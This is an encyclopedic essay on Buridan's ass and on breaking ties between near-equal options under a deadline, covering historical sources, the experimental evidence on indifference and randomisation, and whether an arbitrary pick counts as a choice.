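# Breaking Ties Between Near-Equal Options Under a Deadline, and Whether an Arbitrary Tie-Break Is a Choice

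## Ties, near-ties and deadlines

Buridan's ass is a thought experiment about a hungry donkey standing exactly halfway between two equal bales of hay. The donkey could walk to either bale but has no reason to pick one over the other. If it moves only when it has such a reason, it starves. The example has become the standard illustration of a wider problem in the philosophy of action and in decision theory (the study of how agents decide and how they ought to). An agent that values two options equally, or almost equally, and has limited time will usually end up with one of them, but it is hard to say what brings that about and whether the agent has chosen anything.

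Situations of this kind are common. In 1977, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser took as their model case a supermarket shopper who wants soup and reaches for one of many identical cans. Champagne (2015), in *Don't Be an Ass*, grants that firms pay to put their products in conspicuous spots, but says no law of physics prevents two cans from being the same distance from a customer.

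### Where the donkey came from

The oldest known version of the Buridan's ass problem is in Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, and it involves a man rather than a donkey. Aristotle was discussing an argument by Anaximander, an earlier Greek thinker, about why the earth stays where it is. Anaximander held that the earth sits at the centre and is related in the same way to every extreme point, so no direction suits it better than any other. Because it can't move in opposite directions at once, it stays still. Aristotle compared this with a hair that never breaks, however great the tension, as long as the tension is even along its length. He also compared it with a man who is extremely hungry and equally thirsty, and who has to stay put because he is equally far from food and drink. Aristotle thought Anaximander's view was ingenious but false, because the same argument would keep fire at rest at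 the centre, whereas he held that fire moves outward. He used the man only as an analogy for a body under balanced influences, and didn't ask whether the man could simply choose.

Al-Ghazali, a theologian and philosopher who lived from about 1056 to 1111 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Ghazali*, imagined a man in front of two equally tempting dates. The example belongs to a dispute over whether the world had a beginning. Averroes, the Andalusian philosopher who later answered al-Ghazali point by point, reproduces the exchange in his *Tahafut al-Tahafut (The Incoherence of the Incoherence)*. One objection there starts from the idea that God could have created the world a year or two earlier than he did. If one moment was as good as the next, a will that chose one of them had no difference in merit to go by. The man choosing between the dates faces the same difficulty.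 Al-Ghazali concluded, in a translation that Champagne quotes, that anyone who studies choice must admit "a quality the nature of which is to differentiate between two similar things".

John Buridan taught at the University of Paris in the fourteenth century, but the donkey named after him appears nowhere in his writings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Buridan*, the best explanation of the name is that later critics were mocking his account of free will. Buridan held that the will can put off a choice and do nothing when the goodness of an option is uncertain. His critics found it absurd that freedom could consist in inaction, since a donkey that exercised this freedom between two bales would starve. Spinoza used Buridan's name for the example in his *Ethics*, which he completed in 1676, but the example was already well known. The encyclopedia's *Notes to John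 Buridan* trace the donkey to a logic text of 1597, which mentions it while denying that animals have freedom.

Other versions change the objects but keep the structure. *God's problem of multiple choice* (2005) lists two equally long roads to the same destination (which it credits to Buridan himself), Pierre Bayle's two equally appealing ladies of the court, and Nicholas Rescher's two fresh dollar bills. Champagne suggests that replacing the man with a donkey may have prejudiced the discussion. A donkey that starves between two meals looks stupid, so it is easy to conclude that a sensible creature would never be in its position.

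### Three ways to lack a preference

An agent that prefers neither of two options can be in one of three conditions, and most of what follows depends on distinguishing them.

A *tie* holds when the agent values the options exactly equally. If the donkey values each bale at 10, adding a handful of clover worth 0.1 to the left bale raises its value to 10.1 and breaks the tie. Any improvement the agent cares about has this effect, however small. Champagne stresses that the weights in the balance are preferences, not physical weights, so an extra straw that makes no difference to the donkey leaves the tie in place.

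The *small-improvement test* consists of adding a slight bonus to one option and seeing whether that option becomes preferred. It is mainly used to distinguish a tie from a *preferential gap*, in which neither option is preferred and a small improvement to one still does not make it preferred. For example, suppose someone has job offers as a lawyer and as a teacher and prefers neither. The law firm then raises its salary offer slightly. She would rather have the law job with the raise than without it, but she is still just as undecided between law and teaching.

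Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explains the reasoning behind the test. A and B are the two options, and A+ is a slightly improved version of A. The agent prefers A+ to A but not to B. If A and B were equal in value, the agent would have to prefer A+ to B as well, because anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. So A and B are not equal, even though neither is better. Wang uses the common term "incommensurable" for such options, and the philosopher Ruth Chang describes them as "on a par".

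Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. Learning that he could contribute a little more to the fight than he had thought would leave him as torn as ever. Gaps can also be trivial, as in Wang's example of choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. A coin toss seems a good way to settle the holiday but an inappropriate way to settle the student's future, so a gap does not by itself determine how an agent ought to proceed.

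A gap can be pictured as an unsettled exchange rate between two considerations. Suppose the law job scores 8 for income and 4 for usefulness, and the teaching job scores 4 for income and 8 for usefulness. Someone who counts the two considerations equally gets 12 for each job, which is a tie, and raising the law job's income score by 0.1 breaks it. Someone else might have no fixed weighting and think it reasonable to count either consideration up to twice as heavily as the other.

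| Weighting | Law | Teaching | Law with 0.1 more income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both count equally | 12 | 12 | 12.1 |
| Income counts double | 20 | 16 | 20.2 |
| Usefulness counts double | 16 | 20 | 16.1 |

The rise changes neither lopsided weighting's verdict, so the two still disagree. Law comes out ahead on every weighting she accepts only if its income score rises by more than 4 points. So a gap, unlike a tie, has a width, and a bonus that is too large will close the gap and make it look like a tie. This is one model among several, and it roughly treats incommensurability as a form of vagueness. Wang leaves open whether it is one.

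Options that differ in kind do not always produce a gap in someone's preferences. Wang compares a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. One consumer may value the bundles exactly equally while another has a gap between them, because their preferences differ. Champagne simplifies by arguing that it makes no difference whether someone is stuck between two identical soup cans or between a soup can and a banana, because one can adjust the quantities until the two are equally attractive. That works for an agent whose preferences are *complete*, which means that for any two options it either prefers one or values them equally. But as the quantities change, an agent with a gap may go from preferring the soup to having no preference to preferring the banana, without ever valuing the two equally.

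Standard decision theory assumes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good. Giving each option a single numerical score guarantees this, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Wang therefore argues that AI agents that rank options by one weighted score can represent ties but not gaps, where neither option is better and the two are not equally good.

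The remaining condition is the *near-tie*, in which one option is better than the other, but the difference is smaller than the effort of finding out which. Suppose the left bale is worth 10.3 and the right one 10, but the donkey cannot tell which is better from where it stands. Walking over to inspect both would use energy worth 0.5. Even a perfectly reliable inspection would gain the donkey at most 0.3, so inspecting is not worthwhile. Champagne describes a shopper in a similar position. An experimenter can tell her the weights of two soup cans to any number of decimal places, but at some point she stops caring.

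Near-ties complicate the small-improvement test. If clover worth 0.1 is added to the right bale, the true values are 10.3 against 10.1. The donkey knows that the right bale has improved but not whether it is now the better bale, so it may well be as undecided as before. From the outside this looks exactly like a gap. Some philosophers and decision theorists think that all supposed gaps are like this, and that one option is always better or the two are exactly equal, but the agent cannot tell which. Wang calls this view epistemicism, describes it as a minority position, and rejects it without arguing at length. In support of Wang, Sartre's student could know exactly how much he would contribute to the war and exactly how his mother would fare, and his decision would intuitively be no easier. An epistemicist can answer that the student still would not know how much the one counts against the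 other. Behaviour in the test alone cannot settle this dispute.

### What a deadline adds

Nobody dies in Aristotle's version of the example or in al-Ghazali's. Adding starvation makes it a problem about time. While the donkey can wait without harm, standing still keeps both bales within reach and is worth about as much as eating. Once waiting too long means death, taking neither bale is a separate outcome with its own value. Suppose that outcome is worth 0 and each bale is worth 10. The donkey then has a very strong reason to take one of the bales, but no more reason to take the left one than the right.

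By the same arithmetic, the joke about Buridan seems unfair. On the Stanford Encyclopedia's reading, he held that the will may defer a choice only when the intellect judges it good to consider the matter further, and that deferral is weighed against the other options on its merits. A starving animal with a working intellect would rank further consideration below eating from either bale. Buridan's theory therefore does not permit the animal to delay until it starves, although it gives no reason to choose the left bale over the right.

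Deadlines also turn clear differences into near-ties, because they make it riskier to find out which option is better. Suppose two flats are worth 10 and 10.3 to a tenant who cannot yet tell which is better. If she has a week to decide, a second visit is worth the time and trouble, which she values at 0.1. If she has an hour, a second visit carries, say, a 5 per cent risk of losing both flats. That risk is equivalent to a loss of about 0.5, more than the 0.3 she could gain. She then has good reason to stop comparing and take one, even though the flats still differ in value by 0.3.

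Running out of time is usually the worst outcome, but not always. If both options are unpleasant, an agent may be glad to see the deadline pass. In other cases, an agent who delays can end up with one of the options by default, without ever having settled on it. Sartre's student, for example, stays at home with his mother for as long as he hesitates.

### What causes the selection, and whether it is a choice

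Saying that the donkey "chooses" a bale if it eats assumes that an arbitrary tie-break is a choice, so *selection* is a more neutral word. It means ending up with one option, whatever the cause, such as a reason, a habit of going left, a coin toss or a twitch. Any selection between equal or nearly equal options raises two questions.

One question is what causes the donkey to take one bale over the other. If it walks to the left bale, either something made it go left rather than right, or the outcome was a matter of chance. Saying that the donkey was indifferent does not help because, as Champagne points out, indifference may come before an action but cannot prompt one. We still have to ask what ended the indifference.

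Whether the selection was a choice depends largely on what a choice requires. Champagne begins with a definition by the philosopher James McAdam, under which a choice needs only alternatives and a requirement to settle on one over the other. By that standard, a donkey that walks left because it is hungry has chosen the left bale, whatever moved it. A stricter standard requires a reason for taking one option over the other. The donkey had no such reason, so by this standard it did not choose.

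Knowing everything about what caused a tie-break would not settle whether it was a choice. Suppose a neuroscientist could trace a shopper's reach for one can of soup to a random fluctuation in her motor system. One observer might say that she chose that can, since she meant to take a can and could have stopped her hand. Another might say that she chose to buy soup but just happened to take that can. The two agree about everything that went on in her brain. Philosophers have disagreed in a similar way. Al-Ghazali found a special power of the will in such cases, while Descartes, in a passage that Champagne quotes, called the indifference of someone with no reason to go either way "the lowest grade of freedom".

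Philosophers have taken four main positions on such selections. Some hold that something always favours the option taken, even if the agent never notices it. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser hold that breaking a tie is *picking*, which is selection when no reason favours one option over the others, and they reserve *choosing* for selection based on such a reason. Others argue that the agent's higher-order goal of reaching a decision in time, whichever it is, supplies the reason for the selection. Chang holds that when neither option is better and the two are not equal either, an agent can choose by committing to one, and so give itself a reason it did not have before.

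## The view that something always favours the option taken

On this view, Buridan's donkey poses no real problem. If the donkey walks to the left bale, something attracted it more strongly to that bale, even if no one can say what. An older version of the view is about causes, and a newer one, from economics, is about preferences.

### Leibniz and Spinoza on perfect balance

The German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz thought that a donkey in Buridan's position could not exist in nature. He argued in his *Theodicy* of 1710 that for the two sides to be truly equal, a vertical plane through the middle of the animal would have to cut the whole universe into matching halves. But the donkey's entrails are not symmetrical, and neither is the world beyond the hay. He concluded that something inside or outside the animal would always send it one way. Leibniz granted that a perfectly balanced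 donkey would starve, but he thought that only God could create such a case.

Leibniz's argument rests on the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing happens without a reason why it is so and not otherwise. In the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704, he applied the principle to people. He held that the mind is full of perceptions too faint to notice, like the sound of each wave in the roar of the sea. Together, these perceptions lead a walker to turn left even when left and right seem the same to her. Samuel Clarke, an English philosopher and ally of Newton, objected in letters of 1715 and 1716 that God could place matter in one part of space and not another simply by willing it. Leibniz answered that a will without any motive is a fiction.

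In the *Ethics*, Spinoza accepts that a man who perceives nothing but hunger and thirst, with food and drink equally far away, would die. He says he doesn't know whether such a man should be considered a donkey rather than a human being, just as he doesn't know what to make of someone who hangs himself, or of children, fools and madmen. He had been more definite in 1663, when he wrote that a man who starved in that position would deserve to be called an ass.

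Both philosophers therefore accept that an agent would not move if nothing favoured either side. So if an agent does move, something favoured one side, and al-Ghazali's special power of the will is not needed to explain the movement.

A similar conclusion follows from probability, without Leibniz's principle. Suppose the donkey's liking for each bale can take any value on a continuous scale and depends on freshness, smell and many other things. The chance that the two values are exactly equal is then zero. But this argument works only if every difference between the bales, however small, affects how much the donkey likes them. Some differences may not, such as the extra straw that the donkey doesn't care about.

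### Causes that are not reasons

Leibniz's principle is open to doubt, since some events may happen by chance. But even if every selection has a complete cause, that cause need not be something the agent counts in favour of the option.

The shopper facing identical soup cans might take the one on the right because she is right-handed and the light falls on it. She would lose nothing if someone secretly swapped the cans, and if she were told about the light, she would not count it in that can's favour. She might also take one of two similar loaves because of a faint smell of freshness that she never consciously noticed. If she were told about the smell, she would say that she wanted a fresh loaf. It makes sense to call the smell her reason, because it bore on something she cares about. Leibniz's small perceptions could be of either kind. His argument guarantees only that some cause exists,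 and the options remain tied if that cause is like the light.

A defender of this view could reply that whatever inclines an agent counts as part of what the agent wants. On this account, the light made the can slightly more attractive, so she slightly preferred it. But this reply makes the view true by definition. If "what she most preferred" just means "what moved her", then no selection could count against the claim that people take what they most prefer, and we cannot learn from it whether she had a reason.

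### What one selection reveals

Economists reached a similar view by a different route. Preferences can't be observed directly, so economists infer them from behaviour using the theory of revealed preference, which Paul Samuelson introduced in 1938. On this theory, someone who takes one of two available options *weakly prefers* it, meaning that she likes it at least as much as the other, which allows for ties. Murray Rothbard, an economist of the Austrian school, defended a stronger version in which every action demonstrates a definite preference, so no action can show indifference.

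One observed selection cannot support the stronger version of this view. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, separates an agent's tastes from her behaviour and assumes only that she never takes an option she likes strictly less. An agent who takes A over B might strictly prefer A or might like both equally, and an observer cannot tell which from the selection alone. The difference can matter a great deal to other people. Danan describes a planner deciding between two policies for two citizens. One citizen strictly prefers the first policy, and the other is indifferent but happened to select the second. The first policy is better for one citizen and worse for neither, but a planner who treats every selection as a strict preference will see a conflict of interests and may leave the worse policy in place.

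The indifferent citizen could reveal her indifference by flipping a coin, but Danan points out that nothing obliges her to, because if she is indifferent, taking either option is harmless. Danan instead develops a suggestion the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1954, to apply the small-improvement test to the rejected option, with money as the bonus.

Danan proves, under three assumptions, that the method recovers an agent's tastes completely. The agent must have complete preferences, which excludes preferential gaps. She must always be able to find some slight improvement. And her preferences must be *continuous*, which roughly means that tiny changes in the options never produce jumps in what she likes. One of Danan's examples shows why continuity matters. An agent chooses between bundles of two goods by taking the larger total, and when the totals are equal she takes the bundle with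 more of the first good. Offered 5 and 5 or 4 and 6, she takes 5 and 5. If the other bundle is increased by any amount, even 0.01, she switches. Savage's test therefore classes her as indifferent between the original bundles. But she might care about having more of the first good, only so little that any gain in the total outweighs it. A follower of Leibniz would say this, and the test rules it out by assumption.

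### People who switch when the question is repeated

An experimenter can ask for several selections if one is not enough. For *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) recruited 80 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and had them select from pairs of lotteries. In a typical hard question, one lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth, while the other paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. In other questions, one lottery was clearly better.

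In one part of the experiment, the questions were repeated far apart and without warning. In another, the subjects saw each question three times in a row and knew this in advance. The computer paid out on a single round drawn at random from both parts, so nobody could build a portfolio by varying their answers. In some rounds of the first part, subjects could also pay one token to have the computer flip a coin for them.

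When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90 per cent of subjects gave different answers to it at least once, compared with 71 per cent when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the switching happened on the hard questions. Twenty-nine per cent of subjects paid at least once to have a coin flip decide.

Agranov and Ortoleva reject ties as the explanation for this switching. Exact ties should be rare and occur only between lotteries worth nearly the same. When the question came three times in a row, 38 per cent of subjects switched between two lotteries with exactly equal average payouts, while 48 per cent switched between the pair described above, whose averages differ by 7.25 tokens. Closeness in value was not a good predictor of switching even after adjusting for each subject's attitude to risk. In a questionnaire at the end, only one person explained the switching by indifference.

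Anyone who thinks that something always favours the option taken could explain the switching as noise. In *random utility* models, an agent has a definite preference at every moment, but mood or framing can change it from moment to moment. This is close to Leibniz's picture, with a slightly different balance of small perceptions each time. It fits the 23 per cent of subjects who switched only when the repetitions were far apart. It fits the 61 per cent who switched in both conditions less well, because their preferences would have had to flip within seconds. On hard questions in a row, subjects took a median of 7 seconds over the first answer and 2 seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. That looks more like carrying out a plan than forming a new preference. Of the 52 subjects who switched in this part and whose answers two coders classified in the same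 way, 41 said they had switched on purpose. Still, Agranov and Ortoleva concede that their data do not exclude a model in which preferences really do shift between consecutive questions. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025), in *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, consider a rival possibility, that people who see the same menus repeatedly behave overall like utility maximisers with some ties.

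The other explanation is a preference for randomising. Under standard expected utility theory, an agent never strictly prefers a mixture of two lotteries to the better one. If one lottery is worth 10 to her and the other 9, taking the first in two rounds out of three gives her a mixture worth about 9.7, which is less than she would get by always taking the first. If the lotteries are exactly tied, the mixture is worth the same as either, so she has no reason to pay for a coin. But an agent who judges by several standards at once can strictly prefer to mix. Suppose that lottery A scores 10 by one standard and 4 by another, that B scores 4 and 10, and that the agent cautiously rates each option by its lower score. Each lottery alone rates 4, but an even mixture rates 7 because it scores 7 by both standards. Of the subjects who said that they had switched deliberately, most talked about hedging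 or spreading risk.

Agranov and Ortoleva also found that people want to randomise over wide ranges of value. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), they gave subjects a list of questions in which one option stayed fixed and the other varied, and let them randomise in each. Their overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), reports that subjects deciding between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing wanted, on average, to randomise for every sum between $5.30 and $12. For an agent who prefers more money to less, at most one sum in that range can tie with the gamble.

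So the defender of the view can say that something did favour the mixture these people took. This is a fair reply, but it covers only part of what happened. Suppose that a subject plans to take lottery A twice and lottery B once. Each of the three rounds is equally likely to be the one that pays, so it makes no difference when she takes B. Her taste for mixing gives her a reason to include B but no reason to put it in, say, the second round. She must still select the order arbitrarily, and an unnoticed cause will have to settle which one she takes.

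Results in the 2022 overview also call for caution about what coin flips measure, because how many people leave a decision to chance seems to depend on what the decision is about and how the experimenter words the offer. About a third of subjects in one experiment randomised between €7.50 for themselves alone and €5 each for themselves and another person. Only 6 per cent did so when the options were money and a mug, both for themselves. In another experiment, subjects could get a random draw by answering "I am not sure what to choose", and they gave that answer less than a tenth of the time.

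### Letting people say that they have no preference

Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, used a more direct method, letting people tick as many items as they liked on each menu. His analysis covers 138 subjects at the University of St Andrews, who saw 50 menus of two, three or four items. Each item was a pair of £10 gift cards. One menu, drawn at random at the end, determined the reward. Subjects who had ticked every item on that menu received one of them at random. Those who had ticked only some of the items picked one from the menu, and lost £1.20 of a £2.40 cash payment if it was one they had not ticked.

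When a menu had two items, subjects ticked both 16 per cent of the time. Anyone with a strict preference had a good reason not to, since ticking both meant a 50 per cent chance of getting the worse item. To look for ties across all the menus, Gerasimou counted how many of each subject's 50 decisions he would have to discard for the rest to fit a single ranking. The number was 15 or fewer for 100 of the 138 subjects, but never below 25 for simulated subjects who ticked at random. The best-fitting rankings for 83 of those 100 real subjects contained at least one tie, and the average across all 100 was more than three tied pairs.

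These results are strong evidence against Rothbard's claim that indifference never shows up in action. Most people who were given a way to act on indifference used it at least once. The evidence is weaker on the larger menus, though, because ticking two items out of three carried no penalty and let the subject put off the final decision. Someone with a slight preference and a little doubt about it would have done the same. The rankings also depend on how many decisions one discards as mistakes.

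Two other interpretations remain. A subject with a preferential gap between a bookshop card and a restaurant card might tick both, and the design would treat her as indifferent. Gerasimou has since proposed a method for telling indifference from indecisiveness in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2026). The other interpretation is Leibniz's. Ticking both items shows that a subject doesn't mind which she gets, but it doesn't rule out that something would have tipped her if she had been allowed only one. No experiment of this kind could rule that out, because it is designed to spare people the arbitrary selection.

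### Forced answers in surveys

Surveys can compare people who must choose with people who may decline to. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, given each patient's age, drinking habits and number of young dependants. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in each of 15 questions. Another group of 62 could also answer that a coin flip should decide, and did so 275 times.

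If a coin-flip answer meant a tie, people who would give that answer would presumably split evenly between the patients when forced to pick one. Counting each coin flip as half a vote for each patient should then reproduce the forced group's results. The table compares the two groups. The "majority patient" is the one with more votes in a given question.

| Group and way of counting | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Majority share |
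|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to name a patient | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin flip allowed, flips left out | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin flip allowed, flips split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Neither way of counting matches the forced group, and McElfresh and colleagues reject both statistically. To reach the forced group's 83 per cent, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have to become votes for the majority patient, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike.

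This is some of the better evidence for the view that something favours the option taken, because many people who asked for a coin flip would apparently have leaned towards one patient if forced to answer. But the evidence does not show that they already had that preference. Some may have had one and not wanted to be responsible for acting on it. Others may have been torn and fallen back on a simple rule, such as favouring the younger patient, only because they had to answer.

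McElfresh and colleagues turn several such explanations into formal models. In one, people are indecisive when the options differ in value by less than some threshold. In others, they are indecisive when both options are too unattractive, or when both are very attractive. In another, they are indecisive unless one option beats the other on every feature by a sufficient margin. Only the first model treats indecision as something like a near-tie.

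Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, draw a related distinction between indifference and conflict. A person is indifferent when none of her priorities bears on the question, such as whether a runaway trolley should spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag. She is conflicted when two strong priorities pull in opposite directions, as they would if the trolley could spare either her mother or a thousand strangers. A forced answer looks the same in both cases. In their simulations, a learner that treated forced answers as real preferences could be badly wrong about some aspects of a person's preferences when that person settled indecision at random or by a fixed bias. Letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions the learner needed.

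### Selecting as if there were a preference

An agent who has no preference can still have a reason to act as though she had one, as Danan shows in a theoretical paper, *Randomization vs. selection* (2010). Randomising between options she values equally does her no harm. But if she systematically randomises between options she cannot compare, a chain of decisions can lead to a sure loss of money, which she can avoid by deliberately selecting one of the options instead.

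The job offers from earlier illustrate this. Someone has a preferential gap between law and teaching, and holds an offer from a law firm that includes a £500 raise. She can exchange it for the teaching job and has no preference, so she flips a coin. If she ends up with teaching, she can then exchange that for the law job without the raise, and she flips again. She has a one in four chance of finishing with her original law job without the raise, and no chance of finishing with anything she prefers to her original offer. If teaching and law without the raise were exactly tied, the £500 would make her prefer the law job with the raise, and she would refuse the first exchange. With a gap, she can protect herself by choosing teaching at the first exchange and refusing the second.

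But someone who protects herself in this way leaves a consistent record. She gave up law with a raise to teach, and then turned down law without the raise. An economist who applied revealed preference to that record would conclude that she preferred teaching all along.

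## The view that breaking a tie is picking, not choosing

Someone with no preference can pick as consistently as someone who has one. A shopper who buys soup every week from a shelf of identical cans might always take the left-hand one, because the habit saves her from dithering. An observer might conclude that she prefers left-hand cans. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser used habits like this to argue against the theory of revealed preference in a footnote to their 1977 paper *Picking and Choosing*, as Pettigrew explains in *Normal Rationality*, a review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays. The shopper formed the habit because she had no preference between the cans, so the habit can't be evidence that she prefers the left-hand ones.

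The paper's main claim is that people in the shopper's position pick a can rather than choose it, because they have no reason to take that can over its neighbours.

### What makes a selection a pick

In *Picking and Choosing*, an agent is in a picking situation when she can take at most one of the options, is indifferent between them, and would rather take any one of them than none. In *Opting*, a later essay on life-changing decisions, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest offered a bowl of candies she believes are identical. The guest may take only one, and she prefers one to none.

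Buridan's donkey meets all these conditions, but if any of them fails, there is no need to pick. A guest who may take every candy in the bowl has nothing to select, except perhaps the order in which she eats them. If one candy is bigger and she likes big candies, she has a reason to take it. And if she doesn't care whether she gets a candy at all, she can let the bowl pass.

Indifference here depends on the agent's reasons, so the objects need not be identical. Pettigrew points out that this is why picking is so common even though perfect duplicates are not. People often don't know how two products differ, or know and don't care. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, finds three kinds of case in the 1977 paper. The first is a shelf of near-identical cans. In the second, someone must open one of two doors that look the same, and a treasure lies behind one of them. If the treasure is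 worth 10 and she has no clue where it is, each door is worth 5 to her, although one will give her 10 and the other nothing. In the third, someone books a hotel without comparing the alternatives in detail because the comparison would take too much time and effort.

As the doors example shows, a pick can have enormous consequences. Ullmann-Margalit makes the same point in *Opting*, where she calls picking the realm of "small" decisions but explains that she means the agent's preferences are symmetrical, not that the stakes are trivial. The hotel example is harder to classify as picking because it is a near-tie, and the traveller might well prefer one hotel if she looked into it. She counts as indifferent only if we consider just the reasons she already has, not those she could find.

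In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit quotes Leibniz's remark that "in things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice", and she accepts it, given that choosing requires a reason. Leibniz concluded that nobody ever acts in a state of perfect indifference, but she concludes that people do and that we need another word for what they are doing.

Picks can still have causes. *Opting* distinguishes causes, which are physical, from motives, which are psychological, and reasons, which are logical. So a shopper whose hand goes to a can because of the light has still picked it. Champagne disagrees, replying to the social theorist Jon Elster, who had suggested that something like perceptual salience might explain why an agent picks one option over another. Champagne argues that adding such a cause turns picking into choosing, and wants picking to be a power to act without any prior cause, close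 to what al-Ghazali believed in. But the conditions in *Picking and Choosing* require only that the agent has no reason to prefer one option. They are compatible with a complete causal account of the pick, which makes the view much easier to defend.

### Choosing to pick

The shopper may have a reason for nearly everything she does in the shop. She buys soup because she is hungry and has none at home, and she grabs a can quickly because inspecting them all would take time and gain her nothing. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser can therefore say that she chose to buy soup and even that she chose to pick. It does not follow that she chose this can, because each of her reasons applies equally to the can beside it.

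Elster tries to remove this last step by grouping the tied options. Someone who is indifferent between a red umbrella and a blue one, but prefers either to a raincoat, can treat the two umbrellas as a single option called "an umbrella". She prefers that option to the raincoat, so she chooses it. Champagne objects that nothing in the situation justifies this grouping, since one could just as well group the umbrellas with the raincoat as "things that keep off the rain". The agent sees that there are two umbrellas of different colours, and she doesn't care which she gets. The objection seems right about the tie, because after choosing "an umbrella" she must still leave the shop with the red one or the blue one. But Elster's grouping does accurately separate what she chooses, an umbrella over a raincoat, from what she only picks, the colour.

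On McAdam's looser definition of a choice, the shopper chose the can. But the distinction between picking and choosing still matters when someone asks her to explain herself. She can say that she bought soup rather than pasta because she has a cold. If asked why she took that can and not the one next to it, the best she can say is that she had to take one of them, and she could have said the same about the other can. Those who think that the goal of reaching a decision supplies the reason would accept that answer, but Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser would not count it as a reason for taking that particular can.

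A standing rule complicates this view. Pettigrew describes the rule of always taking the left-hand can as a *second-order decision*, a decision about how to make other decisions. The shopper has a reason to adopt some rule, because it keeps her from getting stuck and may take less effort than randomising every week. But "always left" and "always right" would serve her equally well, so she picks one of them once and no longer needs to pick a can each week.

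Other rules of this kind are better supported. Pettigrew discusses the presumption of innocence, which tells a court to acquit when the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced. People chose that rule over a presumption of guilt because most of them think it worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty. Britain's rule of driving on the left falls in between. Either side would have done, but once everyone else keeps left, a driver has an excellent reason to keep left too. So a rule that people adopted arbitrarily can give them good reasons later. The shopper's habit gives her a much weaker reason, since it only saves her a little time.

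### Why tossing a coin does not remove the pick

Tossing a coin appears to turn picking into choosing. Suppose the shopper decides to take the left can on heads and the right can on tails, and the coin lands heads. She now has a reason to take the left can that she did not have before, because taking it follows from the procedure she adopted.

But before tossing the coin, she had to assign each face to a can. "Heads for left, tails for right" is no better or worse than "heads for right, tails for left", so she has replaced a tie between cans with a tie between assignments. She could toss a second coin to settle the assignment, but then she must assign the faces of that coin too. However many coins she adds, she must assign the faces of one of them without tossing another.

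Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser stop this regress by rejecting the assumption that an agent with no reason to take either option must first do something that gives her one. They think people can simply pick. The shopper's attention happens to settle on one of the cans, and since none of the others looks any better, she takes it. She could pick heads or tails in the same way, but she doesn't need a coin to pick a can.

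The regress supports their view. Everyone agrees that people can settle ties by tossing coins. To do so, they must at some point assign heads to one option without a reason to prefer that assignment. So people can make at least one selection without a contrastive reason, and if they can do it with the faces of a coin, it is hard to see why they could not do it with cans of soup.

A critic might reply that nobody has to pick which option gets heads, because by custom heads goes to the one mentioned first. That may be true, but the shopper still had no reason to mention the left can first. She may have done so because she reads from left to right. If so, the regress ends with a cause that is not a reason, as a defender of picking would expect.

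Someone still has to pick which option gets heads, but a fair coin prevents any bias in that pick from affecting the odds. Suppose two divorcing parents are equally fit to have custody of their child, and the father gets to decide. Without noticing, he favours himself nine times out of ten. If he picks a parent directly, his chance of getting custody is 0.9. If he only picks who gets heads and then tosses a fair coin, his chance is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

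Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser also apply the idea of picking to values. Champagne quotes their conclusion that our values, if we can be said to select them at all, "can only be picked". Any reason for adopting a value seems to rest on another value, and the reasons for that value on yet another, until they run out. In later work Ullmann-Margalit compared our most basic commitments to the axioms of a deductive system, which cannot be proved within it. Ben-Menahem answers that people's convictions are not organised like that. Those who gave up on communism or kibbutz life usually questioned its founding ideals only after seeing results they disliked, much as scientists revise a theory when its predictions fail.

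The word "picked" also fits badly here. Picking requires indifference, and someone who had no values yet could not value two things equally. She would have no preference between one set of values and another, but that is different from valuing them equally.

### Lotteries, deference and hunches

In *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making*, Stone (2014) distinguishes four things an agent can do when her reasons run out: picking, randomising, deferring and judging. Deferring means leaving the decision to someone else, and judging means, roughly, going by a hunch or a trained eye without being able to state the reasons behind it. Stone holds that each may be appropriate in different circumstances.

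How a shopper decides between identical cans makes no difference, except that picking is quickest. In a near-tie, judging has an advantage. The two flats from earlier are worth 10 and 10.3 to a tenant who can't tell which is better. Tossing a coin gives her an average of 10.15. If her hunches about flats are right 60 per cent of the time, following them gives her an average of 10.18, a tiny gain that takes no extra effort.

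Hunches are more dangerous when the decision affects other people. A hospital administrator deciding which of two patients with equal claims should get a donor kidney may feel drawn to one of them, and the feeling may come from prejudice. A lottery keeps her sympathies out of the result. If she defers to a colleague, the colleague's sympathies may affect the result instead.

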